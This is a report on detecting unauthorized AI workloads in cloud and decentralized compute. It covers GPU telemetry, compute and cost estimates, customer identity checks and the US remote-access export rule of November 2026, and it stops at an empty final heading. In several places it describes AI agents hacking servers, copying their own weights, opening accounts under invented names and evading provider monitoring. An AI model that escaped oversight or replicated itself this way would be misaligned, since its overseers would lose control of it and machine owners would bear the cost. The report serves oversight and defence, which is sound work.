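# Detecting unauthorized AI workloads in cloud and decentralized compute

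## What an unauthorized AI workload is and where it can run

A workload is a computing job that runs on rented or owned machines, such as training an AI model or answering requests with one. A workload is unauthorized if it breaks the law, violates the terms of the company renting out the machines, or does something the machines' owner did not permit. In this field, detection means that someone other than the person who started the job notices it, preferably without reading the code or data involved.

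Detecting unauthorized AI workloads matters for both regulation and computer security. Regulators who want rules for the largest AI models need a way to check what developers report about themselves. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes the risk that someone could secretly repurpose a large stock of chips to train models outside usage policies or legal oversight. On the security side, criminals already hijack machines to mine cryptocurrency, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got into real computer systems without authorization during research or security tests.

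### Training, fine-tuning and inference

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that changes the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes data and produces an output. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in that output. The optimizer update then adjusts the weights.

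Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. It uses only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset. The hardware still runs backward passes and optimizer updates, as in other training.

The usual unit for the size of a job is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the FLOP of the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference over the same data. The extra arithmetic uses extra electricity, which is why people hope to detect training from outside.

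Most of this arithmetic happens on GPUs, chips originally made for computer graphics that do many simple calculations at once. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the wider term "AI accelerator", which also includes chips designed specially for AI. A single computer in a data center is called a node and may hold several GPUs. Linked nodes form a cluster that can work together on one job. GPUs also render video, run scientific simulations and mine cryptocurrency, so a busy GPU is weak evidence that it is running AI.

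### Where a model can run

AI developers often get large amounts of computing through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where they rent machines and run software of their choice. Normally the provider splits its hardware into virtual servers and keeps a layer of its own software underneath the customer's. It may also rent out "bare metal" machines, where the customer is responsible for all the software and the provider still controls the network. How much the provider can measure depends partly on whether the customer rents a virtual server or bare metal.

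With a managed service, the provider also runs much of the software, and the customer brings a model, some data or a piece of code. With a model API, the vendor hosts a finished model on machines it controls, and the customer's programs only send it text and get text back. Heim and colleagues count the more flexible managed services as compute provision, but not access to pre-configured models. That boundary makes sense for rules about training very large models, but it fits less well when the concern is a thief who only wants answers from somebody else's model.

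Other arrangements add an intermediary between the machine and the person using it. A reseller buys capacity from a large provider and rents it to others, so the company that owns the hardware may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. A decentralized compute marketplace matches customers with machines that belong to many independent hosts. Workloads can also run on private machines, from a technology company's own data centers to a gaming PC.

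Rahman and Tajdari note that AI governance proposals generally leave out consumer hardware. This is reasonable for training the largest models, but inference doesn't always need much hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives figures for models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs on two NVIDIA H100 data-center GPUs, which rent for $5–8 an hour, and two smaller Qwen models each run on a single A100 at $1–2 an hour. The most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and many more chips.

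An AI agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as executing commands or visiting websites. The program can run on a laptop while the model runs in a vendor's data center. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents hosted in the cloud, agents embedded in another company's online software, hybrids, and agents that run entirely on local machines. The more of an agent runs locally, the less outsiders can see. Because a small number of cloud providers run the strongest models, Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to those providers the most reliable structural place to look. This only works for agents that depend on a hosted model, since an agent using its own copy of a downloadable model on a rented GPU doesn't need to send such traffic.

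### Known customers, thieves and rogue copies

Suppose a company rents a cluster under its real name, tells the provider it will run a customer-service chatbot, and instead trains a model that the law required it to report. The provider knows the customer's identity but is wrong about the workload. Rahman and Tajdari call this kind of evader a cloud tenant, which controls the software it installs but not the host's operating system or the hardware. They contrast the tenant with a hardware operator, which owns or runs the machines and hides training from an outside regulator. The operator is in principle harder to monitor because it controls all the software a regulator might take readings from.

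A thief runs the workload on somebody else's account or machine. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an example from the summer of 2026. The security company Symantec set up a decoy AI server, and an attacking agent revealed all of its instructions to it. The agent was meant to find exposed AI systems, steal credentials and install a cryptocurrency miner, leaving the victims to pay for the computing and for the tokens, the units of text by which vendors bill for model use. Symantec counted more than 127,000 outside requests to its decoy but gave no number of victims, so the scale of the damage is unknown.

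A rogue copy is an AI model running where no accountable person or organization has chosen to run it. For example, an agent might open a cloud account under an invented name, pay with money it obtained online, and install a working copy of itself there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines this kind of self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, onto other machines without human supervision.

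The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from the nonprofit METR, assesses AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It uses a broader category, "rogue deployment", which means a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, including agents on the developer's own machines. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reported on 9 October 2026 that AI systems had broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but that full escape remained hypothetical. There are therefore real thieves to study, but the case for looking for escaped copies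 rests mostly on what models can do in tests.

These cases can be hard to tell apart. People wrote the instructions for the agent that Symantec caught, but then allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Whether a criminal or a model chose the target hardly matters to the owner of a hijacked machine, but it matters a great deal to an investigator, who can trace a theft to a person but may find no person behind a rogue copy. A rogue copy that pays for its compute looks like a customer. It may break no rule about what customers run, but it is still unauthorized because the provider gave permission to an identity that belongs to no real person.

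### Why sensors cannot settle whether a job is allowed

An AI workload is authorized if a contract, a licence or the owner's instructions permit it, and that permission leaves no physical trace on the chip. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on Monday under a valid licence and repeats the identical job on Tuesday, after the licence has lapsed, the GPU does the same arithmetic and draws the same power on both days.

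Machines produce telemetry, routine readings such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. NVIDIA's GPUs have a built-in interface for their sensors and counters, called NVML. A provider can use such readings to attempt workload classification, which means inferring the kind of job without reading its data. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses NVML readings to infer whether a monitored GPU is training. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) describe a cruder clue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*: clusters used for inference need constant internet traffic to serve customers, whereas training clusters typically read data stored on site. Either method identifies the kind of workload but not whether it is authorized.

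A detector's published detection rate is the share of target cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other cases it flags. If the target is training, both rates measure how well the detector recognizes training, not whether it can tell if the training is authorized. If a provider hosts a thousand training jobs and one is forbidden, a flawless training detector flags all thousand, including the 999 from customers who did nothing wrong.

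The kind of workload can be evidence of unauthorized use when the permission specifies which kinds are allowed. For example, if a customer promised to run only inference, optimizer updates on its GPUs are evidence that it broke that promise. The kind of workload would also matter under the international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which, according to Rahman and Tajdari, would restrict or prohibit training above certain sizes and allow inference. In both examples, the measurement has to be compared with the customer's declaration or the text of the rule to tell whether the workload is unauthorized.

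For illicit inference there is often no such shortcut. A stolen model can run the same forward passes as the licensed original. If the thief has instead stolen an API key (the password a program uses to reach a hosted model), the model runs on the vendor's own hardware as usual, and only the user is unauthorized.

Heim and colleagues judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider could not check which model a customer has loaded without looking directly at the customer's code or data, which providers by design do not typically inspect. Two hardware techniques may change this. Confidential computing hides a customer's code and data from the operator of the machine. Attestation uses a key held in hardware to sign a statement of the machine's hardware and the software it is running. Together they might let a customer prove something about a job and keep the rest secret. However, a customer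 hiding an unauthorized workload benefits from the secrecy and has no reason to volunteer the proof.

### Who could notice

Several parties see some part of an unauthorized workload. The table gives what each of them ordinarily has to work with.

| Possible detector | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Customer identity, billing records, telemetry, physical access | The customer's code and data |
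| Marketplace | Account and payment records for customers and hosts | Physical access to the machines |
| Host | Physical access to its own machine, and the machine's telemetry | The customer's real identity |
| Account owner | Its own bills and usage logs, and knowledge of what it ordered | Readings from the hardware underneath |
| Chip maker | Control over the design of sensors and attestation, and sales records | Knowledge of who uses a chip after the sale |
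| Regulator | Licences, mandatory reports, and legal power to demand records or inspect | Telemetry, until somebody supplies it |

The data that providers collect varies in reliability. Heim and colleagues reviewed it and found that identity data is the easiest to fake. Customers can falsify much of it, including names, billing addresses and the IP addresses they connect from. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller establishes who a customer is, who controls it and what risk it poses, are meant to make this harder. Billing data, such as which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours, is very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. Power and network readings fall in between, since a customer can change them by changing the job, probably with some loss of performance.

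With physical access, the regulator or another auditor can take measurements that do not depend on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, measured a GPU's power draw with a probe around its supply cables. An auditor using this method would need access to the hardware and would probably have to keep monitoring on site.

The account owner has the fewest detection tools of any party in the table, but only it knows first-hand what it authorized. A provider that sees a sudden burst of GPU rentals has to guess whether the customer is growing or has had its password stolen, unless the customer tells it.

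When an AI developer owns its data centers, the provider and the customer are the same company, so the most useful row of the table is no longer independent. Heim and colleagues warn that provider and customer may then collude, and suggest supervision like that used in finance, whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator.

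## Estimating how large the workload to be found is

A provider with tens of thousands of GPUs cannot look closely at every customer, so it helps to know roughly how big an unauthorized workload would be. A few multiplications give an estimate, based mainly on how many parameters the model has (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and how many tokens it processes.

### Memory needed for inference

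To run a model at a reasonable speed, GPUs have to hold all of its weights in their own memory. The requirement is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes. Users can round parameters to one byte or half a byte, which reduces memory use but usually loses some accuracy. Working memory stores intermediate results for the text the model is processing, so it grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests.

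Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, has 122 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights fill 122 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so two can hold the model with 38 GB left for working memory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also reports using two H100s for this model, with weights of about 119 GB. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need four H100s. The "A10B" in the name means that the model uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, since the next token may use different parameters.

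GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is much larger. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives its size as 744 billion parameters and more than 1 TB. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take about 1.5 TB. Holding them requires 19 H100s, not counting working memory, or three standard servers with eight H100s each. At one byte, the weights take 744 GB, which is more than one server can hold, so a customer would probably rent two. At half a byte, one server is enough. Running a model of this class therefore takes between eight and 24 H100s, depending on how much accuracy the customer will give up to shrink the weights.

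Smaller models fit on consumer GPUs, and some fit on less capable hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that a 9-billion-parameter model could set up inference on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Zhou and Freeman also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. According to Tom's Hardware, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, so for now speed limits such hardware more than memory does.

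### Arithmetic needed for training

The usual estimate for training is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes six FLOP per parameter and token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes four. The optimizer update adds little because it happens once per batch of many tokens. Inference takes only two because it has no backward pass. For a model like Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the formula uses the 10 billion parameters active for each token.

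Converting FLOP into time requires the chip's speed. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, but chips in a real training job spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Assuming the job reaches 40% of this peak, each GPU does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. If it reaches only 30%, the times below are a third longer.

The first case is a fine-tuning job. Someone takes a model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on 1 billion tokens, perhaps to remove its safety training or teach it a specialized subject:

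6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This comes to about 295 GPU-hours, or 37 hours on one server with eight H100s. Full fine-tuning commonly takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every weight. A model with 70 billion parameters would then need about 1.1 TB, more than the 640 GB on eight H100s. The 37-hour estimate therefore assumes a memory-saving method, such as training a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. A customer who wants full fine-tuning can rent 16 or more GPUs for a correspondingly shorter time, and the total GPU-hours stay about the same.

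The second case is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a model counts as a frontier model under California's 2025 law SB 53. For example, training a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 33 trillion tokens would require this much compute. At 40% of peak speed, the run takes 70 million GPU-hours. Finishing in 100 days requires about 29,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, they draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. The run is roughly 238,000 times as large as the fine-tuning job.

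### What the hardware costs to rent

H100 rental prices vary widely. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, which the GPU marketplace Akash updated in November, puts most on-demand rates for single GPUs between $2 and $7 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. Akash sells this capacity itself, but other listings show a similar spread. Amazon charged $5.97 per GPU-hour for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) puts Google's on-demand list price at about $11.06 and reports H100s on smaller clouds and marketplaces for under $1.50.

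The table applies two of these rates to the cases above. The two inference rows assume one byte per parameter and 30 days of continuous running.

| Workload | H100s | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.39 | Cost at $11.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | 1,440 | $4,900 | $16,000 |
| Running GLM-5.2 | 16 | 11,520 | $39,000 | $127,000 |
| Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 8 | 295 | $1,000 | $3,300 |
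| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 70 million | $240 million | $780 million |

A customer renting 29,000 GPUs would negotiate a contract, so the last row is only a guide to the order of magnitude. For a hijacked account or machine, the figures estimate the victim's loss, since the thief pays nothing.

Prices also have not fallen steadily as chips age. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40% as demand for AI services soared. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median price for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, though the listings behind the median changed from month to month. An alarm set at a fixed dollar amount would therefore catch very different amounts of computing depending on the provider and date, so GPU-hours for a named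 chip are a steadier unit.

### Workloads that copy themselves

If a copy can make more copies, the hardware needed to run one is a poor guide to the size of the total workload. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested this ability in May 2026 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The researchers instructed AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model on it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

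Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47 (19%). Excluding refusals, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33%), and another small model failed all 25 of its attempts. The researchers also tested models whose weights are not public, giving them the Qwen weights to install in place of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

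Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with a new copy continuing from each machine. It finished in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. For comparison, the study cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

The largest transfer a defender could notice on the network is the 119 GB of weights for the largest Qwen model, which takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second. Traffic after that can be very small, because a token of English text is about four bytes. A copy sending 1,000 tokens per second would take almost a year to send 119 GB. A defender therefore has only a short time to look for a large transfer, and AI companies and their customers move files of this size every day. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from a public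 model library, as an ordinary customer would.

The tests were much easier than real conditions. Each server had one simple weakness and no defensive software, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The researchers think finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the lab. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The success rates are evidence that the models can install and start a copy once they have access, but much weaker evidence that they could get into a well-run data center.

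The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the component skills separately. Its benchmark, RepliBench, includes tasks such as buying compute from a cloud provider and passing a financial service's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that on 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 scored below 5%, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access. AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment and simulated outside services where possible. It considers a model that cannot do the component tasks probably unable to replicate by itself, but does not claim that a model that passes every task could replicate in practice.

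The Palisade tests include newer models than AISI's figures cover, and they suggest that models have since improved at the weak stage. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gained full control of the target server in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gained control in 35 of 36 and got a copy working in 29. Almost all of the progress was in moving the weights and starting the model after the break-in. Neither AISI's figures nor the Palisade tests measure whether a model would try this without being told to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts.

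The size of the smallest model that can copy itself determines the smallest machine worth watching, but the evidence on that size conflicts. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in the Palisade tests, whereas Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The two studies set different tasks, which may explain the difference. In Zhou and Freeman's test, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but it stayed on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on each device. Tom's Hardware rightly objects that this does not show a small model replicating itself across consumer hardware. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on the test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect replication on cheap devices to be slow, with the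 number of copies taking days to double.

### Which workloads stand out by size

A provider would be unlikely to overlook the 10²⁶ FLOP run. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon's H100 and H200 clusters scale to 20,000 GPUs. The run would take about 146 days on a cluster of that size. Few companies can supply that much compute, and those that can will know the customer. The remaining ways to hide such a run are to lie about its purpose, divide it among providers, or own the data center. If the run is divided, no single provider can measure its full size, so someone would have to combine records from several providers to detect it.

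The fine-tuning job is at the other extreme. It occupies one server with eight H100s, a standard product at both Amazon and Google, for a day and a half. An alarm sensitive enough to catch it would go off for every customer who rented such a server over a weekend. Thresholds designed for frontier training are far higher. A limit of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules, corresponds to about 760 H100s.

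Inference is just as hard to pick out. Two GPUs running day and night could be a rogue copy or a small company's chatbot. A thousand copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would use 2,000 H100s, but even they may go unnoticed if they run on a thousand different accounts, because each provider would see only small customers. The owner of a hijacked account is more likely to notice, because an extra $4,900 a month is conspicuous to a business that normally rents no GPUs. For a provider, finding workloads of this size depends on knowing who the customer is and what the machines are doing.

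A rogue agent can also do without GPUs by paying for access to a commercial model, where its requests mix with those of the vendor's other customers. Zhou and Freeman, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, list "a model that scams people for compute credits" among the forms autonomous replication might take. Bollinger and colleagues argue that as AI systems do more of their reasoning during inference, stolen weights will become a less central concern and what an agent does with its access to a hosted model will matter more. They rate traffic to model vendors as only moderately feasible to monitor, and note that the cloud providers and vendors who can see it are not the organizations now watching for loss of control. Unlike the owner of a hijacked GPU server, a vendor that recognizes the agent's account can cut it off from the model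 at once, although an agent with a second account could continue.

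## Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks should tie each account to a person or company that the provider can name and, if necessary, hold responsible. This should make it harder for an agent to open an account, or to open another after losing the first.

Proposals to check the customers of compute providers are modeled on banking rules. US law requires a bank to understand the purpose of each customer relationship, build a risk profile from it, watch for suspicious transactions and keep the customer's details up to date. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) describes these duties; in it, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) penalized Bank of America for violating the Bank Secrecy Act. Microsoft suggested something similar for AI, and Egan and Heim (2023) later worked out a full scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer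 Scheme for Compute Providers*.

### The procedure

Suppose a company that the provider has never heard of asks to rent 1,000 H100s for three months. At the median market rate of $3.39 an hour, the order is worth about $7.3 million. A full check, based mostly on the requirements that Egan and Heim list, would go like this:

1. Identify the customer. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compares them with government registries.
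2. Find the beneficial owners, meaning the people behind the company. Egan and Heim use FinCEN's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider records each owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity-document number.
3. Screen these names against lists, such as the US sanctions list and the Entity List of foreign organizations subject to export restrictions. Strong ties to a country of concern also count as a warning sign.
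4. Ask about end use. The customer describes in general terms what the compute is for and whether it will rent any of it to others.
5. Set a risk tier by the amount of compute. Small customers get a light identity check, and those near a set threshold get the full procedure.
6. Verify payment. The provider confirms that the account paying the bill belongs to the customer. If the source of the money is unclear, the customer may have to explain it or lose access.
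7. Recheck when use changes, for example if the customer buys far more than its project needs, or if a supposed chatbot company's usage starts to look like training.
8. Keep records of whom the provider accepted and refused, and report customers who match a high-risk profile to the government.

A customer that intends to break the rules can still have genuine documents. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) notes that a valid incorporation certificate does not show a bank what an account is for, or whether later activity fits that purpose. Egan and Heim concede that compute providers will find a stated end use difficult to verify, since both training and inference can take a lot of compute. They suggest starting with facts the provider already has from the order, such as the type of cluster, the networking between GPUs and the hours used. If a company says it is running a small chatbot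 but insists on very fast links between all 1,000 GPUs, the provider has a reason to ask again what the GPUs are for.

### Egan and Heim's threshold

Egan and Heim would start full checks at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Outside estimates put this at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that takes 14 million GPU-hours and costs about $48 million at $3.39 an hour. The three-month order above comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15% of the threshold, so the company would not face full checks.

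The proposal sets a high threshold because the most dangerous capabilities are expected to appear in models trained with the most compute. A high threshold also limits the cost to a few large providers and to customers who can afford it. The threshold is measured in FLOP because a provider can calculate that from the chip-hours it bills, without access to the customer's code or data. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

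Providers can't always tell in advance who will reach the threshold, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%. A customer that reached 100% without completing the checks would lose access. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much. An order large enough to reach the threshold involves thousands of GPUs and usually a negotiation with the sales team, so the provider should know about it in advance.

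I̶n̶f̶e̶r̶e̶n̶c̶e̶ complicates this.

An inference service that runs 1,600 H100s around the clock for a year also uses 14 million GPU-hours. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes inference, but a provider that counts only chip-hours would flag this customer too. Egan and Heim also note that developers experiment and rerun jobs, so a project's total compute may be two to four times what the training run itself uses.

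The threshold is far too high to catch a rogue copy. A copy running on two H100s would need about 800 years to use 14 million GPU-hours. In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider AI models that seek compute to replicate, and recommend making sure that whoever gets compute is a legitimate legal entity, which only the light check on every account could do.

### US rules on cloud identity

The light check has a longer legal history than the full one. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 13984, to make US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify the identity of foreign customers. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. Egan and Heim found in 2023 that providers still had no such obligation.

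President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a second duty: providers were to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that covered both duties and would also extend the identity checks to foreign resellers of US cloud services. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation left in place the 2021 order that authorized the identity checks, but providers do not have to follow a proposed rule. Even a final rule would be aimed at foreign customers, and a rogue copy could claim to be an American customer.

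Export controls, which developed separately, barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced US chips but apparently let them rent the chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there began serving China. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government explicitly restrict such rentals. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

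### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, acted without the new statute. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while the agency was still collecting comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November 2026 and the end of the comment period as 19 January 2027.

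The central provision is a data-center end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on how the buyer will use the chips. A seller needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data center that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

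The control also applies to chips already in place. If a data center in Malaysia buys its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's workload across several of its own data centers, because the rule counts the total compute in "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. Two unconnected providers that each rent 500 H100s to the same customer don't obviously fall under this definition.

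Sellers have to ask about their customers' customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects an exporter to obtain and keep records of the data center's KYC checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of its customers. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, an exporter might have been better off not asking, because the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows.

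Data centers that already served these companies on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift and does not specifically define "significant" for this purpose, though the bureau seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind.

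Law firms also describe the covered customers differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies that are merely located in a restricted country or controlled by owners there. The rule's summary supports a narrower reading, in which the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while ownership and control are things sellers and data centers must ask about. On that reading, a French company with a Chinese minority shareholder would have to disclose the shareholder but would not need to be treated as a Chinese company.

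It is less clear whether a data center must add its covered customers together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s at one site. Together they exceed the threshold, though none comes close alone. WilmerHale describes counting the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests a combined total, but the bureau's background text refers to "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others.

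### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

758 H100s exceed the threshold. For NVIDIA's newer B200, the number is 334, according to the National Law Review's toaster article. The table compares the threshold with workloads from the previous section.

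| Workload or hardware | H100s | TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | 31,664 | 0.3% |
| One eight-GPU server | 8 | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| Running GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter | 16 | 253,312 | 2.1% |
| Smallest group above the threshold | 758 | 12,000,656 | 100% |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 459 million | 3,826% |

TPP measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures the total work done, so a customer can exceed one threshold without exceeding the other. The 1,000-H100 order has a TPP of 15.8 million. If the customer were Chinese and the data center were in Malaysia, the order would exceed the new TPP threshold from the first day, although it reaches only 15% of Egan and Heim's. A customer with 757 H100s stays under the TPP threshold no matter how long it uses them. In a year, at 40% of peak speed, it could do roughly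 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, nearly half of the estimate for GPT-4.

The rule does little about rogue copies. It targets foreign companies, and a rogue copy has no headquarters or parent company. A rogue copy would also have to use hundreds of GPUs to come near the threshold. According to the toaster article, the rule also does not cover compute rented from data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

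One exception again raises the problem of verifying end use. According to WilmerHale, the licence requirement does not apply if the data center provides the compute only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The customer must use the system exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting content. A data center that cannot inspect the customer's code has to take the customer's word or check it against some other measurement.

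### The dispute over legal authority

Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology sent abroad. When a customer abroad rents a GPU, the chip stays where it is and only data and results cross the border. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the earlier position of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set out in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed in 2014, was that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export rules.

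The bureau calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. It already required a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, and it now also places a condition on the use of chips whose sale it had the power to control. The extension is harder to justify when the use changes after the sale, because the operator may be a foreign company that ships nothing and only accepts a new customer. The bureau's case then depends on whether accepting that customer counts as a "transfer" of the chip.

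WilmerHale sees this as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority, and notes that the bureau had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The lobbying weakens the bureau's position but does not show that it lacks the authority, since an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

The bureau now reads a 2023 rule as already requiring a licence where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data center's compute, and it urges companies that violated this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. A data center operator that relied on the older cloud opinions has a reasonable complaint, whatever a court decides about future rentals.

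### Rules outside the United States

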